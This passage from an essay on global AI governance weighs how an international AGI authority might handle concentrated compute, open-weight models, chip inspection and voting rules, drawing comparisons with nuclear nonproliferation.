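Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies own most advanced AI. *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, reports that the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, although its data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

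A government without advanced AI therefore depends on foreign companies that have not signed any treaty, as well as on foreign governments. Private ownership also benefits such a government, because companies want customers abroad, whereas nuclear-weapon states do not sell their warheads. As a result, many countries can use advanced AI, but very few can decide how to build it.

Advanced AI can also fund its own improvement, whereas a nuclear arsenal costs money every year. An AI company can spend its revenue on more chips, train a better system and earn more. Epoch AI finds that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world's total has grown. This cannot continue indefinitely, since a company that already used most of the world's AI chips could expand only as fast as factories made new ones. But if AI also speeds up science, weapons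 development or AI research itself, a lead of a year or two could become much harder to reverse.

Okolo and Raji see the same process in government. States and companies with more resources gain influence over AI rules, and the rules then help them keep their position. An authority that allocated reserved seats by compute would formalise that link.

Growth of this kind could also put one of the two leaders far ahead of the other. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. An authority designed around two equal powers could end up with only one leading power. So far, however, the gap in model performance has been much smaller than the gap in resources.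 According to Stanford HAI, the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

### Differences that narrow it

States without advanced AI of their own could legally come close to matching the leaders, which states without nuclear weapons have never been able to do. They can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model works. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. A government with enough chips to run a large model could therefore have something close to the best available without paying to train it.

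CNAS finds that most countries with national model projects already adapt open-weight models to their own languages and needs. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 used one from the Llama family, made by the American company Meta. Adapting open models narrows the divide but leaves those countries dependent on a foreign company's decision to keep publishing new ones. A country can keep an old copy for ever, but the country would fall behind if new versions were closed.

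Copying also makes inspection harder. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that inspectors can control nuclear weapons because these require rare materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mostly software. This is right about finished models, but training a frontier model still requires thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors can find and visit. An authority could therefore monitor the training of advanced AI much more easily than its spread.

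An authority could also ban the publication of the most capable models. This might do more to preserve the divide than any rule about seats, because it would remove the cheapest way for countries without advanced AI to keep up. But there is a serious case for a ban. Gomes cites British government researchers who found that people can strip a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

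Gomes replies that companies' closed models have a similar weakness if customers can retrain them, and that restrictions push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million of American AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the prices Scher and colleagues use, that sum would buy about 5,000 H100s, more than 300 times the size of the chip group they would monitor. The sum is about 0.02 per cent of what the American companies are spending in 2026. The case shows that smugglers can get around restrictions, but smuggling on this scale would not give anyone a frontier programme.

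Gomes would prefer to let models circulate and to put checks in the chips that run them, under a multilateral institution with a role like the IAEA's. This would keep open models available to poorer countries. But whoever controlled the checks would have considerable power over every country that bought the chips, so the institution's voting rules would matter as much as before.

### The argument over two classes

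Okolo and Raji argue that Western governments and large companies write AI rules that overlook the priorities of the "Global Majority", their term for socially and economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for example, covers electronic waste, data centres' water use and the loss of local knowledge. An authority that dealt only with catastrophic risk would not address these concerns. That could still suit African governments if the alternative was to let the leading AI states write the rules on these issues too.

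The deeper objection is to being bound by rules without any control over them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses two tests from political theory that help make this objection precise. A decision is legitimate if those it binds could accept the reasons for it. People are free from domination if they have a practical way to challenge and override decisions that affect them. A wise council of two powers might pass the first test, since most governments could accept a well-explained limit on dangerous AI, but it would fail the second, because other countries would depend on the council staying wise.

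Defenders of two classes argue that each additional developer of very powerful AI raises the risk of disaster. If each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, two developers create a yearly risk of about 2 per cent and twenty create one of about 18 per cent. Real developers are not equally careful, and their risks are not independent because they copy one another's methods and mistakes. A small group might also misuse its power in ways that more competition would prevent. But the argument is sound for accidents, whether the additional developers are in rich or poor countries.

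This supports having few developers, but it has no bearing on how many states should vote on what those developers may do. Countries that do not build advanced AI may be better placed to judge its risks, because they have less money at stake in a risky project. They might also be too cautious about benefits that would go mostly to others, so there is a reason to give the states that build advanced AI some power to block decisions.

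Defenders also fear that a large body would act too slowly. Chesterman notes that AI is moving fast and there is no consensus on it, while action is difficult even on climate change, where scientific agreement is fairly clear. Reserving seats for the leading AI states would not necessarily prevent delay, since mostly powerful members delayed the IAEA Board's first finding against Iran. An AGI authority could let its staff suspend a dangerous training run for a few days and then have a broadly elected board confirm or cancel the order.

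### Compared with having no authority

Even an unequal authority might be an improvement for the states with the least power in it. At present they have no inspectors in American or Chinese laboratories and no vote on what those laboratories build. They also live with rules made elsewhere. Okolo and Raji describe how European AI law influences other countries, an effect scholars call the "Brussels Effect". Refusing to create an authority because it would be unfair could leave these governments even less informed about the risks they face.

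But the divide could narrow even without an authority. AI prices are falling, open models are widely available, and countries such as India are building their own capacity. An authority that closed these routes to advanced AI could leave a country worse off than having no authority at all.

The authority's effectiveness therefore depends largely on whether inspectors could visit the leading states. If the United States and China were exempt from compulsory inspection, as the nuclear-weapon states are, inspectors would be sure of access to only about a tenth of the world's AI clusters, measured by performance. Such an authority could slow the spread of advanced AI to new countries, but it could not prevent a disaster caused by the countries most likely to build the first very powerful system.

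A state without advanced AI would give up some freedom to train or copy powerful models by joining the authority. In exchange, the authority should at least inspect the leading AI programmes and give that state access to the findings. If it did neither, the state would have a good reason not to join. Some governments might hope to repeat with AI India's success outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their own AI programmes could bring them wealth or military power, but would not protect them from an accident in someone else's laboratory.

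### One vote per state

Giving every state one vote would remove the advantage of the AI leaders but create a different inequality. India has more than 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu has about 10,000, yet each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. China and India together have about 35 per cent of the world's population but 1 per cent of the votes. Members with about 8 per cent of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority.

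Weighting votes by population would represent people more equally than giving each state one vote, but it would not always favour countries without advanced AI. China's share would rise from about half a per cent to 17 per cent. African states would lose influence, because they hold 28 per cent of the votes in the UN General Assembly but have about 19 per cent of the world's people. The United States would have about 4 per cent, far less than it would accept in a body that regulated its largest companies.

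A decision could instead require a majority of states that also represented a majority of the world's population. Small states could not then impose a rule on most of humanity, and China and India could not block one alone. Blocking a decision by population would take at least seven countries, even if they were the most populous: India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Large developing countries would have more weight than under one vote per state. However, governments would still cast the votes, and many of them are not accountable to their own people.
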